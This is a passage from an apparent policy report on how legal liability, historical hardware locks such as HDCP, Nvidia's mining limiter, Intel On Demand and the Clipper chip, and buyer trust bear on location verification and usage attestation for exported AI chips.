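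Ignorance still gives a chipmaker some legal protection, because deliberate avoidance usually means suspecting something and choosing not to check. A chipmaker that has never built a location check is in a better position than one that switches the check off for a suspicious customer or tells its staff not to read the results. But now that Fleet Intelligence is free, a seller that sees red flags and doesn't ask the buyer to enrol may find that choice harder to explain.

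The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule requires due diligence on who owns and controls customers, which gives companies little reason to adopt location checks. The rule's new control on data centres serving Chinese companies depends on what the exporter knows "at the time of the transaction", according to Morrison Foerster. What the exporter learns later doesn't make the original sale a breach of that control, though it matters for the next sale.

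Usage attestation could give chipmakers more knowledge that exposes them to liability than location checks do. Under the 2025 guidance, a seller may need a licence if it knows that a cloud company will train AI models for Chinese firms and that the models will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Today a chipmaker can usually say it doesn't know what its customers compute. If its chips reported large training runs, and it also knew that the cloud company's main customer was Chinese, it would lose part of that defence. This gives chipmakers a legal reason to avoid usage reports, or to design them so that only the customer or a regulator can read them.

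### Civil suits and shareholders

People harmed by a diverted product can sue its maker, which adds to the risk of government penalties. Survivors of Russian attacks on Ukraine and relatives of victims have sued American technology companies on these grounds. *TI, Intel, AMD and Mouser Successfully Move Ukrainian Lawsuits to Federal Court* (Curriden, 2026) reports that lawyers for five Ukrainians filed suits in Texas in December 2025, accusing Texas Instruments, Intel, AMD and the distributor Mouser of selling chips to intermediaries that they knew, or should have known, were supplying Russia.

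At a hearing in May 2026, the companies argued that federal export law barred such claims under state law and that nobody had linked their chips to the specific attacks. The plaintiffs replied that export rules required sellers to know their customers and look for red flags, as Curriden (2026) recounts in *Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits*. When Judge Sidney Fitzwater asked how a court could tell what ordinary care required, the plaintiffs' lawyer answered, "Expert testimony and common sense."

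Fitzwater dismissed the case on July 1 because the plaintiffs had not shown that the companies' conduct caused their injuries. But he also ruled that federal law did not block the claims (Curriden, 2026, *Judge: Ukrainian Plaintiffs Failed to Plead Causation*). Other judges need not follow that ruling, but future plaintiffs with better evidence of causation can cite it.

Location records might supply some of the evidence plaintiffs need, because a chip that reported its serial number and position would be easier to trace from seller to user. Plaintiffs would still have to connect a particular cluster of AI chips to a particular weapon or attack. The cluster's location wouldn't establish that connection, but a record of what it had computed might.

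A case against Ubiquiti, a New York maker of networking equipment, tests more directly whether remote data creates liability. DiCello Levitt's complaint on behalf of Ukrainian civilians, *Kovalenko et al. v. Ubiquiti Inc* (2026), alleges that Russian forces use the company's long-range antennas to coordinate drone attacks. The plaintiffs say the devices reveal their serial numbers and city when they contact Ubiquiti's servers for software updates. They argue that Ubiquiti therefore knew banned devices were in Russia and occupied Ukraine, and broke export rules by continuing to send updates. They also call the lack of a remote kill switch a design defect, and point out that SpaceX deactivated unauthorised Starlink terminals in the same war.

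Ubiquiti stopped sending updates to Russian internet addresses around September 2025. The plaintiffs cite this partial remedy as proof that it could have located the devices all along. Their lead lawyer, Scott Gilmore, said that "the company can see where that technology is operating" in DiCello Levitt's *U.S. Tech Company Ubiquiti Sued* (2026). By mid-August Ubiquiti had not responded to the allegations and no authority had charged it over them, according to TechRadar's *US lawsuit accuses Ubiquiti of 'helping' Russian drones against civilians in Ukraine*.

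Negligence law can also hold a company liable for lacking a safety device. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios that would have warned them of the weather. Few tug operators supplied radios at the time, but the court decided that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a useful device. Plaintiffs could make the same argument about cheap location checks, and it would apply to chipmakers that had chosen not to know where their chips were.

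One of the two main ways shareholders can sue is to claim that the company misled them, as Seagate's investors did in 2023 after Seagate agreed to pay BIS $300 million over hard drives it had sold to Huawei. To win, they have to show that executives knew their statements were false or were reckless about whether they were true. If Nvidia had been receiving location reports from chips in China when Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, shareholders could have used those reports as evidence against him.

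Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf. Under the law of Delaware, where Nvidia is incorporated, directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for detecting serious legal risks, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. Location software helps directors meet the first duty, but it also makes it easier to prove that they ignored warnings. Such suits rarely succeed, but investors can also punish a company by selling its shares. Ubiquiti's shares fell 8% the day the news outlet Hunterbrook published its investigation in January 2026, according to the complaint. At the $65 billion market value the plaintiffs give, an 8% fall is about $5 billion, roughly 20 times Applied Materials' penalty.

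### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a legal promise that a company won't face a penalty if it follows certain steps. For verified chips, BIS could promise not to penalise a seller for the original sale if it had enrolled the chips, investigated every alert within a fixed time and reported what it found. That would remove much of the seller's legal reason to avoid location data.

Neither BIS's 2025 guidance nor the published summary of the November rule contains such a promise. In 2004 BIS proposed a new definition of knowledge and a safe harbour for exporters that dealt with red flags in a prescribed way. It adopted neither, and the old definition still applies.

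Congress has focused on reporting duties. The Chip Security Act as first introduced would have made exporters report credible evidence of diversion, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Huizenga's June 2026 amendment would have let the Commerce Secretary require a report whenever a check could not rule out that a chip had gone to a forbidden country. Companies would first have had a reasonable time to verify or repair the check, which is the closest the amendment came to a safe harbour. A breach would have counted as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act, and a prompt report would not have protected the seller from a penalty for the original sale.

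Even so, a mandate would weaken the legal incentive to stay ignorant of diversion. A chipmaker that adopts checks voluntarily gains knowledge that its competitors can avoid, but the amendment would have required every exporter of covered chips to have some way to detect diversion.

### What would settle the net effect

Existing rules probably make verification a net legal benefit for a chipmaker that would respond to alerts by stopping sales and going to BIS. The benefit is larger for a company that sells directly to many little-known buyers than for one that sells mainly to server makers and can leave much of the vetting to them. Companies that doubt they could follow up thousands of alerts have reason to hesitate.

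BIS could reduce the uncertainty by publishing answers to practical questions, such as how long a GPU can go without checking in before the seller must investigate, and whether a security update to a diverted chip is a prohibited service. The Ubiquiti case may show whether a court accepts routine device data as evidence of knowledge. A ruling for the plaintiffs on that point would worry any company that collects location data but has no process for acting on it.

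The most informative event would be a BIS settlement with a company whose location software had detected a diversion. If BIS reduced the penalty because the company had reported the alert promptly, lawyers could recommend the software to other chipmakers. If BIS used the alerts to prove that the company knew about the diversion, and gave it little credit for reporting them, lawyers would probably advise chipmakers to have the software's reports sent to someone else.

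## Earlier locks and remote controls: copy protection, mining limits and paid features

Nobody has yet seen how BIS treats a company whose location software detects a diversion, so chipmakers have to guess how a built-in check would affect them. Older restrictions offer some evidence. Since the 1990s, electronics companies have sold screens that won't show some films, graphics cards that slow down when mining cryptocurrency, and processors with features that stay off until the customer pays. Some companies wanted the restriction for their own pricing. Others accepted it because an outsider controlled something they needed, and chipmakers would be in that position if export licences came to depend on verification.

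### Copy protection on films

HDCP (High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection) encrypts video between a player and a screen to stop people from copying it by connecting a recorder. Intel developed it and released the first version in 2000. AACS (Advanced Access Content System) encrypts the film on the disc itself, and the Blu-ray Disc Association lists it among the protection systems for Blu-ray.

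Film owners wanted both systems. Device makers had little use for them, since customers don't want a television that sometimes blocks the picture, but a player that can't play the latest films is hard to sell. Film owners pass their demands to device makers through a series of contracts. A company that makes Blu-ray players needs an AACS licence, and such licences may require HDCP on the player's video outputs, according to Digital Content Protection's *HDCP License Agreement* (2024), the contract that device makers sign with Intel's licensing company. Streaming contracts can work the same way. A television licence in Law Insider's *Common use of Digital Outputs Clause in Contracts*, a collection of contract wording, requires the service to withhold high-definition versions of current films from computers unless it "reliably and justifiably knows" that the computers comply.

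The HDCP licence is cheap. A device maker pays $15,000 a year, plus a fee for the secret keys in its products, which is $15,000 for a million keys. A company that makes a million televisions a year pays about 3 cents per television, and a company that makes 10,000 pays $1.80 each.

In return, the device maker agrees not to include a switch or service menu that turns the protection off. Its products must withstand screwdrivers, soldering irons and widely available debugging software, and be difficult to defeat with professional equipment. A company that seriously breaches these rules must pay its profits on the devices concerned, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $8 million. Film owners that have joined the system can also sue to stop the sales. A company that supplies HDCP components to other manufacturers must check just before delivery that the buyer holds a licence, and auditors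 may inspect its records. AACS LA (2022), the body that licenses AACS, uses the same structure of licensed keys, compliance rules and robustness rules.

HDCP also contains a delay-based distance check much like the one IAPS proposed for AI chips. Under Digital Content Protection's *HDCP Interface Independent Adaptation Specification* (2012), the player sends the screen a random number, and the screen has to return a value that it can calculate only with a secret the two devices share. The attempt fails if the answer takes longer than 7 milliseconds, but the player may try up to 1,024 times with a new number each time. A screen that needed no time to calculate could pass from 700 km away over fibre, so the limit stops someone from relaying a film to another continent but can't confine it to one living room. Microsoft's *Proximity Detection*, part of one of its protocol specifications, has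 the same 7-millisecond limit and also restricts how many routers the message can cross.

The HDCP designers also kept a device's calculation time from inflating the measured distance. Newer devices can do the slow calculation first and signal when they are ready. The clock then runs only while the player sends one half of the result and the screen returns the other half. A chipmaker could use the same method to set a tighter limit on how far away a GPU could be, but it would have to trust the GPU not to release its half early.

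Copy protection also allows a limited form of remote disabling. Film owners can distribute lists of screens whose keys have been copied or leaked, and players stop sending protected films to any connected screen on the list. The screen still works for everything else. Digital Content Protection can also revoke a key if the US National Security Agency, a court or another government authority requires it. The device maker normally gets at least 15 business days' notice. If it objects, an arbitrator decides whether the grounds for revocation exist.

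AACS and HDCP have poor security records. Hackers had extracted AACS keys by early 2007, less than a year after the first players went on sale. In 2010 the master key for the first generation of HDCP appeared on the internet, and Intel confirmed that it was genuine. Device makers kept paying for licences because film owners still required the protection. The HDCP licence also protects device makers from injunctions if HDCP fails through no fault of theirs. Newer versions followed, and AACS LA's *License AACS* now offers one for Ultra HD discs. Most buyers notice the protection only when an old screen or adapter won't show a picture.

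### How an export licence differs from a film licence

Much of this arrangement would carry over if BIS took the place of the film owners. BIS would be an outsider seeking a restriction that chipmakers and their customers would not have chosen, and it controls access to valuable foreign markets. It can set a technical standard, test products against it and penalise companies that cheat. A chipmaker would build the check to keep its access to those markets, much as a television maker pays for HDCP so that its sets can show protected films.

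The main difference is that film owners put their offer in writing, so a device maker knows the fee, the rules and the penalties before it designs anything. Digital Content Protection can amend the specification, but not in ways that materially raise the cost of implementing it, and companies have 18 months to adopt the changes. BIS has made no comparable offer to chipmakers. Huizenga's amendment would have let the Commerce Secretary turn incentives into requirements, the kind of tightening that the HDCP contract limits.

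Film owners also earn money when people watch their films, so they lose revenue if their terms are too strict for device makers to accept. BIS earns nothing from an approved export, and its officials are more likely to face criticism for a diverted shipment than for a lost sale.

Under AACS contract wording reproduced by Law Insider, a product that has passed compliance testing is safe from damages and injunctions on the points the test covered. BIS has never offered chipmakers a similar safe harbour for verified chips.

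Chip buyers also have alternatives that television makers lack. A television maker that refuses HDCP can't turn to a rival studio selling the same films without copy protection, but a foreign data centre that dislikes American checks can consider Chinese chips, even if they are slower. The checks would also benefit some buyers more than others. A Malaysian neocloud might get an order approved by accepting a check, while American cloud companies that don't need a licence would get nothing for accepting the same one.

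The HDCP check also stays within the customer's own equipment. The player tests the screen, and nobody else learns the result. The licence bars device makers from using the keys or identity numbers to identify people or to collect information about individual devices. Location verification is meant to send that kind of information to an outsider, so consumers' acceptance of HDCP is weak evidence that data centres will accept chips that do so.

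Someone who defeats the protection on a film can give copies to millions of people, but defeating the location check on one GPU hides only that GPU. Location checks can therefore remain useful after many individual failures, as long as no single flaw works on every chip. But smugglers can afford better equipment, because the markup on one large order would pay for tools far more advanced than the soldering irons that HDCP devices have to withstand.

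### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021 gamers struggled to buy graphics cards because cryptocurrency miners were buying them in bulk. Mining Ethereum, the main currency mined on graphics cards, meant repeating a calculation called hashing as fast as possible. In February, Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter called Lite Hash Rate, which detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed without slowing games. Nvidia later extended it to most of the RTX 30 series. Nvidia wanted to discourage miners and get more cards to gamers, according to KitGuru's *Nvidia removes Lite Hash Rate limiter with its latest graphics driver*.

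Nobody outside Nvidia required it to limit mining. The company had a large gaming business to protect, and it began selling separate cards for miners at the same time, so it still had something to offer them. It also lost few sales because of the limiter, since other customers would buy any card that miners didn't, as with scarce AI chips in late 2026.

The limiter didn't hold for long. Nvidia accidentally released a driver without it early on and withdrew it, but miners already had copies, according to TechPowerUp. Nvidia then introduced a stronger version, and developers of mining software worked to bypass it because each improvement earned their users money every day. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* reported in 2022 that NiceHash's software could restore full speed on all but two of the limited models.

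In September 2022 Ethereum switched to a system that doesn't need mining, and Nvidia removed its mining limiter from new drivers the next month. In *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*, PC Gamer tested an RTX 3080 Ti on a related currency and found that its speed rose about 37%, from 75 million to over 103 million hashes per second. The magazine dismissed the suspicion that Nvidia wanted to sell old stock to miners, because mining was no longer profitable. TechPowerUp concluded that the limiter had failed to ease the graphics card shortage, which ended only when cryptocurrency prices crashed and Ethereum mining stopped.

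### Nvidia's ban on gaming cards in data centres

Three years earlier, Nvidia introduced a restriction that has lasted much longer and uses no technology. At the end of 2017, the company changed the licence for the driver software of its GeForce and Titan gaming cards to prohibit "datacenter deployment", except for blockchain processing. A GeForce GTX 1080 Ti cost $699, while a Tesla V100, the data-centre model, cost over $9,000, according to The Register's *Nvidia* (2018). The V100 was about 20 times as fast at high-precision arithmetic, but many users didn't need the precision and had been putting the cheaper cards in servers.

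Nvidia said it had never designed gaming cards to run around the clock in crowded racks. Data Center Dynamics reported that many people saw the change as a way to make customers buy the more expensive Tesla cards. A technician who supported a medical research institute told The Register that it was "frankly disgusting" to expose researchers to legal threats. Nvidia replied that it didn't intend to stop non-commercial research below data-centre scale, and that it would discuss other cases with the users concerned. TechPowerUp (2017) named Sakura Internet, a large Japanese data centre company, as the first to receive a notice.

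The ban works because the card is of limited use without Nvidia's drivers. Customers own the card but only license the software, so Nvidia can set conditions on the software that would be hard to set on the hardware. The company did not describe any way of detecting violations and relied on breaches coming to its attention. The threat of a dispute probably deters large operators more than small businesses with a few cards, because large operators have reputations to protect and need Nvidia's goodwill for future orders.

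Nvidia's GeForce licence still contains the clause. The licence also commits customers not to take the software to any country, or use it in any way, that BIS prohibits. People who install Nvidia's gaming drivers have therefore long made contractual promises about location and use, and Fleet Intelligence would add a way to check such promises for data-centre chips.

### Intel's pay-to-unlock processors

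Intel has twice sold processors with features that customers had to pay extra to switch on. In 2010 it offered buyers of a cheap Pentium, the G6950, an upgrade code for about $50, but dropped the scheme soon afterwards. In 2021 it unveiled a similar scheme for servers called Software Defined Silicon, later renamed Intel On Demand. Intel shipped some of its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors with special-purpose circuits disabled, including units that speed up encryption and data movement. The scheme also covered Software Guard Extensions, which creates protected areas of memory for confidential computing.

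Intel offered customers two ways to pay for On Demand features, a one-time licence or a charge based on use. Selling features this way let the company make fewer processor models and still charge more to customers who wanted more features, as ETCentric's *New Chip Licensing Model Introduced with 'Intel On Demand'* explained. To activate a feature, an administrator read the processor's unique identity number, entered it on a website and installed the key that came back. Lenovo's *Enable Intel On Demand* describes these steps for its servers, after which the customer could choose to upload a report on the processor's configuration. For customers who paid by use, the processor recorded their use of the paid features and issued the figures as a certificate.

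That certificate is the closest thing to usage attestation that a major chipmaker has sold. It covered a few optional features and did not show the seller what a customer was computing, but Intel had built a chip that measured its own use and reported the result in a form meant for another party.

Buyers disliked the scheme because the circuits were already inside processors they had bought, so it looked as if Intel wanted them to pay twice, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. The article also doubted that On Demand had ever caught on. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* found no trace of it in the newer Xeon 6 processors. Intel stopped work on the supporting software on November 10, 2025, according to TechSpot, and removed many of the web pages about it. TechRadar compared the end of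 On Demand with that of the Pentium scheme 15 years earlier. None of these accounts mentions attackers breaking the lock, and On Demand seems to have ended because too few customers wanted the locked features.

Data-centre customers accept some paid locks. Nvidia charges for software that divides one GPU among several virtual machines, and the software limits performance if it can't get a licence from a server, which customers can run on their own premises. Buyers apparently object less to paying for software that does something new than to paying to unlock circuits they think they already own.

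### The Clipper chip

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law cites the Clipper chip, which the US government designed, as a warning against location checks. The Clinton administration announced the chip in April 1993 as a voluntary standard for encrypting phone calls. Each chip had its own key, split between two federal agencies, so investigators with legal authority could obtain both parts and listen to the calls. AT&T had been planning a phone with ordinary encryption but used Clipper instead, and the government ordered several thousand of the phones.

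The Clipper chip's government access mechanism did nothing for private customers, who could buy other encryption without it. In a 1994 Time/CNN poll, 80% of Americans opposed the chip once they had heard what it did. Foreign companies had even less reason to buy phones whose keys were held by the US government. Also in 1994, the AT&T researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat the government's access and keep the encryption, so the chip might not have helped catch the criminals it was meant for. The government had given up on it by 1996.

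The closest precedent for trading export licences for a built-in feature came next. US rules at the time restricted exports of strong encryption. At the end of 1996 the Commerce Department's export bureau (later BIS) agreed to let companies export stronger products than before for two years if they committed to developing "key recovery", a way for authorised officials to obtain the key to encrypted data. Dozens of companies submitted plans, so the offer of licences influenced them. But customers showed little interest in key recovery, and foreign companies could sell encryption without it. The government dropped the condition for those products around the end of 1998 and lifted most of the remaining limits in 2000.

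### What separates the cases

| Lock | Who wanted it | What the maker gained | How it turned out |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDCP and AACS | Film owners | The right to make devices that play their films | Keys leaked, but device makers still pay for licences |
| Lite Hash Rate | Nvidia | More cards for gamers, and a market for separate mining cards | Software defeated it in 2022, and Nvidia removed it that October |
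| GeForce data-centre ban | Nvidia | Sales of more expensive cards | In its licence nine years later |
| Intel On Demand | Intel | Fees for extra features, and fewer models to make | Abandoned by November 2025 |
| Clipper chip | US government | A government order | One phone, and abandoned by 1996 |

Hackers broke HDCP and AACS, and the GeForce ban has no technical mechanism to break, yet all three lasted because film owners and Nvidia control something customers keep needing. Film owners keep releasing films and Nvidia keeps releasing drivers, so a company that defies either one risks its future supply. Clipper's sponsors had no such hold over private buyers, who could use other encryption, and Intel's customers could leave the locked features off and use the rest of the processor.

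A lock also works better when the buyer gets something for accepting it. People who buy televisions with copy protection can watch new films. Clipper gave its users encryption, but they could get encryption elsewhere without the government's access. Lite Hash Rate was supposed to benefit gamers, who probably welcomed it, but it restricted miners, who gained nothing from it and had good reason to defeat it.

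Whether the maker could charge for a restriction mattered less than one might expect. Intel was the only maker in the table that charged buyers to remove a restriction, and its scheme failed. The charge may be why the scheme attracted so much resentment for so little revenue. The GeForce ban earned money indirectly by steering customers to more expensive cards. Device makers pay a few cents for HDCP and recover it in the price of a television.

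Purely technical locks lasted longer against weaker attackers. Miners shared software, so once one developer broke a lock, the others could immediately do the same. Nvidia's mining limit, Lite Hash Rate, lasted a little over a year against them, and part of that time depended on Nvidia not making mistakes with its own drivers.

These five cases are too few to prove a general rule. People remember them because they caused arguments, and there are probably other restrictions that buyers accepted without complaint. The cases also mostly involve consumers or small buyers, whereas a few hundred companies buy most AI chips and negotiate directly with the seller.

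### What the cases predict for location verification

Location verification could end up like HDCP, because a party outside the sale wants it, it is cheap to add, and the buyer benefits if it helps get an order approved. If BIS published terms allowing verified chips to go to Malaysia or Thailand without individual licences, HDCP's history suggests that Nvidia and AMD would adopt the check within a product generation or so. They would probably build little more than the terms required. The security of the checks would therefore depend on the written standard, and chipmakers would keep installing them even after someone had found a way around the first version.

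Without published terms, the GeForce ban is the better guide to what Nvidia might require. Nvidia can make Fleet Intelligence a condition of sale, just as it made data-centre use a breach of its GeForce driver licence, and customers that depend on its chips will mostly comply even if they object. Such a condition lasts only as long as the maker sees a benefit. Nvidia benefits from the GeForce ban whenever a customer buys a Tesla card instead, but a location requirement would lose much of its value to the company if Washington lost interest in chip diversion.

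Intel's experience suggests that chipmakers shouldn't charge customers separately for proving where their chips are, and Nvidia has kept Fleet Intelligence free. A company that needed the proof for a particular contract might still buy a paid version, but too few customers would enrol for it to expose smugglers.

Nvidia undid its own Lite Hash Rate mining limiter by mistake, which shows the risk of relying on software for such checks. But a miner who got around the limiter earned more, and Nvidia had no list of cards that should have been slow. A smuggler who blocks a location check, by contrast, can leave a gap in Nvidia's records. Faking a signed answer is also harder than making a card run fast, as long as the chip protects its key.

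### What the cases predict for usage attestation

The precedents for usage attestation are less encouraging. Lite Hash Rate was designed to recognise only cryptocurrency mining, which is an easy target because it repeats the same calculation. AI training is more varied, and developers change their methods every few months. If a chip had to distinguish forbidden training runs from permitted work, users would probably try to get around it too, and they would be more likely to succeed, at least if they were a state or a large company.

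Counting how much a chip computes is simpler than classifying the work it does. Intel's processors did a limited form of this counting, and nothing suggests that customers managed to falsify the figures, although the scheme may have had too few users for anyone to try. A total reveals less about a customer's business than a description of the work would, but it also doesn't show whether a month of heavy use was for training or for millions of people using a chatbot.

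A chipmaker might choose to meter its chips so that it could charge by use. Nvidia already separates customers by what they do with its chips, as its mining cards and its blockchain exception show. If it wanted to charge more for training than for running finished models, it would need a way to tell them apart. Customers would resist, as Intel's did, and large ones could threaten to buy from AMD or build their own chips. But a meter built for billing could later serve another purpose, as confidential-computing attestation did in Fleet Intelligence.

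Clipper suggests that buyers care who can read a chip's usage reports. It gave the government a way to listen to users' calls, which is far more intrusive than reporting a monthly total of computing. But a foreign company might see both as American access to its affairs, and if a competitor sold chips without the feature, it could buy those instead, as phone buyers could in 1994. A report that only the customer could read, and could choose to show to a regulator or business partner, would avoid most of this problem.

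BIS could also offer licences in exchange for usage reports, for example to data centres that want to serve Chinese companies above the threshold in the November rule. The key-recovery episode suggests that dozens of chipmakers would promise to develop the feature if a promise was enough to get the licence. Most would then build it slowly while they waited to see whether customers wanted it and whether the government would drop the condition first.

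## Whether buyers trust chips that report on themselves

Chipmakers can lose customers over a reporting feature that works as designed if those customers object to whoever receives the reports. Data centre operators already monitor their own GPUs, and companies that rent GPUs want proof that the machines are genuine. But in 2025 China's internet regulator treated the possibility of tracking as a security threat, and American trade associations expect friendlier governments to worry about it too.

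### What operators want to know about their own machines

Training a large model uses thousands of GPUs that keep exchanging results, so one faulty GPU can hold up the rest. A hypothetical operator renting out 10,000 GPUs at $3 an hour would earn about $263 million a year if they never stopped, and would lose $2.6 million for each 1% of lost time. A free tool that spots overheating chips and badly configured drivers is therefore easy to recommend to operators, whatever they think of export controls.

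Nvidia based Fleet Intelligence partly on its experience running hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud service. Early users included Lambda and IREN, a data centre company. Chuan Li, Lambda's chief scientific officer, praised the tool for catching failures and early warning signs. His comment was bound to be favourable because Nvidia published it in its own announcement, but it is about reliability and doesn't mention location. Nvidia benefits too, because it plans to collect anonymous fault data from all enrolled machines and use it to predict failures.

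Operators also have some use for the integrity check. A company that buys GPUs through several resellers can confirm that each GPU is genuine and runs unaltered firmware, then download the results for its customers or auditors.

More than 100,000 GPUs are enrolled in Fleet Intelligence, but that total is a poor measure of voluntary demand because some cloud companies reportedly had to enrol to be official Nvidia partners. The total also doesn't show how many owners enrolled for the health alerts and how many wanted proof of location.

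Reuters reported in 2025 that Google already tracked where its own AI chips were in its data centres, for security reasons. This suggests that location matters to owners, but it is weaker evidence that buyers would trust chips that report on themselves. Google designs and owns the chips and reads the reports itself, while a neocloud that sends reports to Nvidia has to trust Nvidia with the information.

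### Proof for the company that rents the machine

A company renting a GPU usually can't inspect it. With confidential computing, the company can keep its data or AI model encrypted, request a signed statement from the GPU, and send the decryption key only if the statement shows that the chip is genuine and its protections are on. If the check fails, the machine's owner has received only encrypted data.

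The CAIS Action Fund notes that Nvidia markets attestation for confidential computing and that major cloud providers use it. The fund sees a location check as a simple extension of the same technology. The engineering may be similar, but in confidential computing a customer checks the operator, whereas in location verification the chipmaker or a government does. Operators gain from customer checks because these may attract customers who would otherwise keep sensitive data off rented machines, but they gain from location checks only if somebody rewards them for passing.

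It is less clear how many customers would pay for such proof. Cloud providers presumably offer attestation because they expect some demand. But Intel On Demand, which charged extra for several features including Intel's form of confidential computing, was discontinued because it attracted too few customers. Some buyers may want the protection as standard and resent paying extra for it, in which case a chipmaker would profit from it mainly through higher sales.

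Customers might also want proof of location for their own reasons. A bank that has promised to keep its records in one country could ask a cloud company for evidence that the GPUs handling them are there. A delay-based check is often precise enough for that, but it would not detect copies of the records stored elsewhere. This kind of demand may be what ITI meant by "valid commercial reasons" for location checks.

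### Who would want proof of what a chip has computed

Nobody sells usage attestation for AI chips yet, so any estimate of demand is a guess. The simplest use would be checking a bill. A company that rents 1,000 GPUs for 30 days at $3 an hour each pays $2.16 million. If the provider secretly gave 5% of that time to someone else, the customer would overpay by $108,000, and a signed usage record could expose the shortfall. Only the customer would need to see the record, so foreign buyers would have little reason to fear it. But customers can already detect slow jobs by timing them, so they might not pay much for the extra assurance.

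Under the EU's AI Act, training a model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations can bring extra obligations, so a developer that stayed below the threshold could benefit from proving that to a regulator. An Nvidia H100 GPU can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If it sustains 40% of that rate, it performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, and 2,900 such GPUs would reach the threshold in 100 days.

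Signed records from the developer's GPUs would show how much work those GPUs did, but the developer could have used another 2,900 that didn't report. The records would therefore prove only a minimum for the computing the developer used. To prove that it used no more, the developer would also have to account for every other chip available to it. That is much easier when nearly all chips report, so a developer that adopts usage attestation before others do benefits little.

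States that agreed to limit AI training would face the same problem on a larger scale. Each would want to read the other's reports but would be nervous about sharing its own. China would be unlikely to accept signatures that depend on Nvidia's keys unless it could check them independently, and the United States would be just as wary of Huawei's. A shared system that both sides had inspected might satisfy them. But this demand would come from governments, and it would give a chipmaker a commercial reason to build the feature only if those governments paid for it or made it a condition of buying.

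### The H20 dispute

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over concerns that its H20 chips could be tracked and turned off remotely, and demanded an explanation and supporting documents (Fortune, 2025). In its notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were already mature.

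Lawmakers had introduced the Chip Security Act less than three months earlier, and Nvidia would not announce its monitoring software until December. A proposal in Congress was therefore enough to give Beijing grounds for a public complaint, and a chipmaker may face suspicion over location checks even if it doesn't build them.

Nvidia answered in early August with a blog post in English and Chinese, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported. The post reassured Chinese buyers and urged American policymakers to drop proposals for hardware features that track or disable chips. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denied that the company's chips contained any of the three and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. It compared a hardwired kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

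In the post, Nvidia also argued that features such as "find my phone" differ from backdoors because they are optional and under the user's control. It supported tools for diagnostics and performance monitoring, provided they ran "with the user's knowledge and consent". That position allowed for Fleet Intelligence, an optional service that Nvidia announced four months later. Customers would install it themselves, and it could not change a GPU's configuration.

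The November 2026 requirement weakens some of these promises more than others. Neoclouds outside the United States will know that the software is there and can read its code. Nvidia still can't use it to switch off a GPU, even one it discovers was smuggled to China, as Tom's Hardware noted. But consent means less when a company that refuses could lose its supply of chips. Foreign buyers who were reassured by the word "optional" in 2025 have reason to wonder which other assurances might change.

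### What happened to Nvidia's sales in China

China, including Hong Kong, accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026, down from 13% the year before, according to The Next Web (2026). The drop is weak evidence of distrust. The summons came halfway through the fiscal year, which ended in January 2026, and the United States had blocked H20 exports for several months before that. The figure also covers everything Nvidia sells in China, including gaming cards.

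A smaller share of revenue doesn't necessarily mean smaller sales, either. If total revenue grows by 44%, a fall in share from 13% to 9% leaves sales unchanged. Nvidia's revenue grew by more than that in fiscal 2026, so it probably earned more from China than in the previous year.

The H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, is a better test because several dates are known. President Trump decided in December 2025 to allow sales to China. In late January, Beijing cleared three of its largest technology companies to buy the chip, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. A month later, a US enforcement official told Congress that Nvidia had still sold none, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In March, Nvidia confirmed an order and was restarting production, according to 3DTested.

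Reuters reported that American security requirements had held up shipments, which explains part of the delay. Chinese import policy seems to explain much of the rest. Reuters said Beijing was trying to balance its need for AI chips against its wish to develop its own industry. If fear of tracking had been the main obstacle, Beijing would have had little reason to approve a faster Nvidia chip six months after the summons. The fear may have been sincere, but it was also a convenient argument for buying Chinese chips.

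Black-market sales in China also show that any distrust of Nvidia was too weak to outweigh buyers' need for its chips. By June 2026, an American crackdown had pushed the price of a smuggled server with Nvidia's B300 chips to about $1 million there, nearly double the US list price, The Next Web reported. These buyers have the most to lose from a location check, which would expose an illegal purchase. They may take precautions, such as keeping the servers off the internet, so the price doesn't prove that they trust Nvidia.

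The H20 dispute doesn't show how many sales a reporting feature would lose, because both governments were restricting trade in the same months and Nvidia's chips didn't contain the feature the regulator was complaining about.

### Worries in friendlier countries

ITI gives the most detailed account of allied governments' concerns. Flynn wrote in DQI that some governments were trying to replace American software with open-source alternatives, that others had banned official use of certain American products, and that traditional allies were telling companies that "U.S. vendors need not apply" for contracts. These examples involve software, and none resulted from tracking AI chips. But they suggest that a government already uneasy about American suppliers could see a reporting feature as confirmation of its concerns.

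Foreign customers have gained a reason to take these concerns seriously since Flynn called them unfounded. In June 2026, according to The Next Web, the US government ordered Anthropic to shut down its most powerful AI models over a reported way around their safeguards. A foreign company that relied on those models could not have prevented this. Owners are better protected against such an order if nobody can switch off their chips remotely, which gives chipmakers a reason to keep a chip's reporting features separate from any ability to disable it.

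Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia impose la traçabilité de ses GPU IA aux néoclouds étrangers* (2026), a French trade press article, said of the November requirement that Nvidia's control of its GPUs would no longer stop at borders. It described Nvidia as trying to watch its distribution channels more closely without losing foreign markets. It reported no refusals by French companies, but it appeared only a day after Nvidia's announcement.

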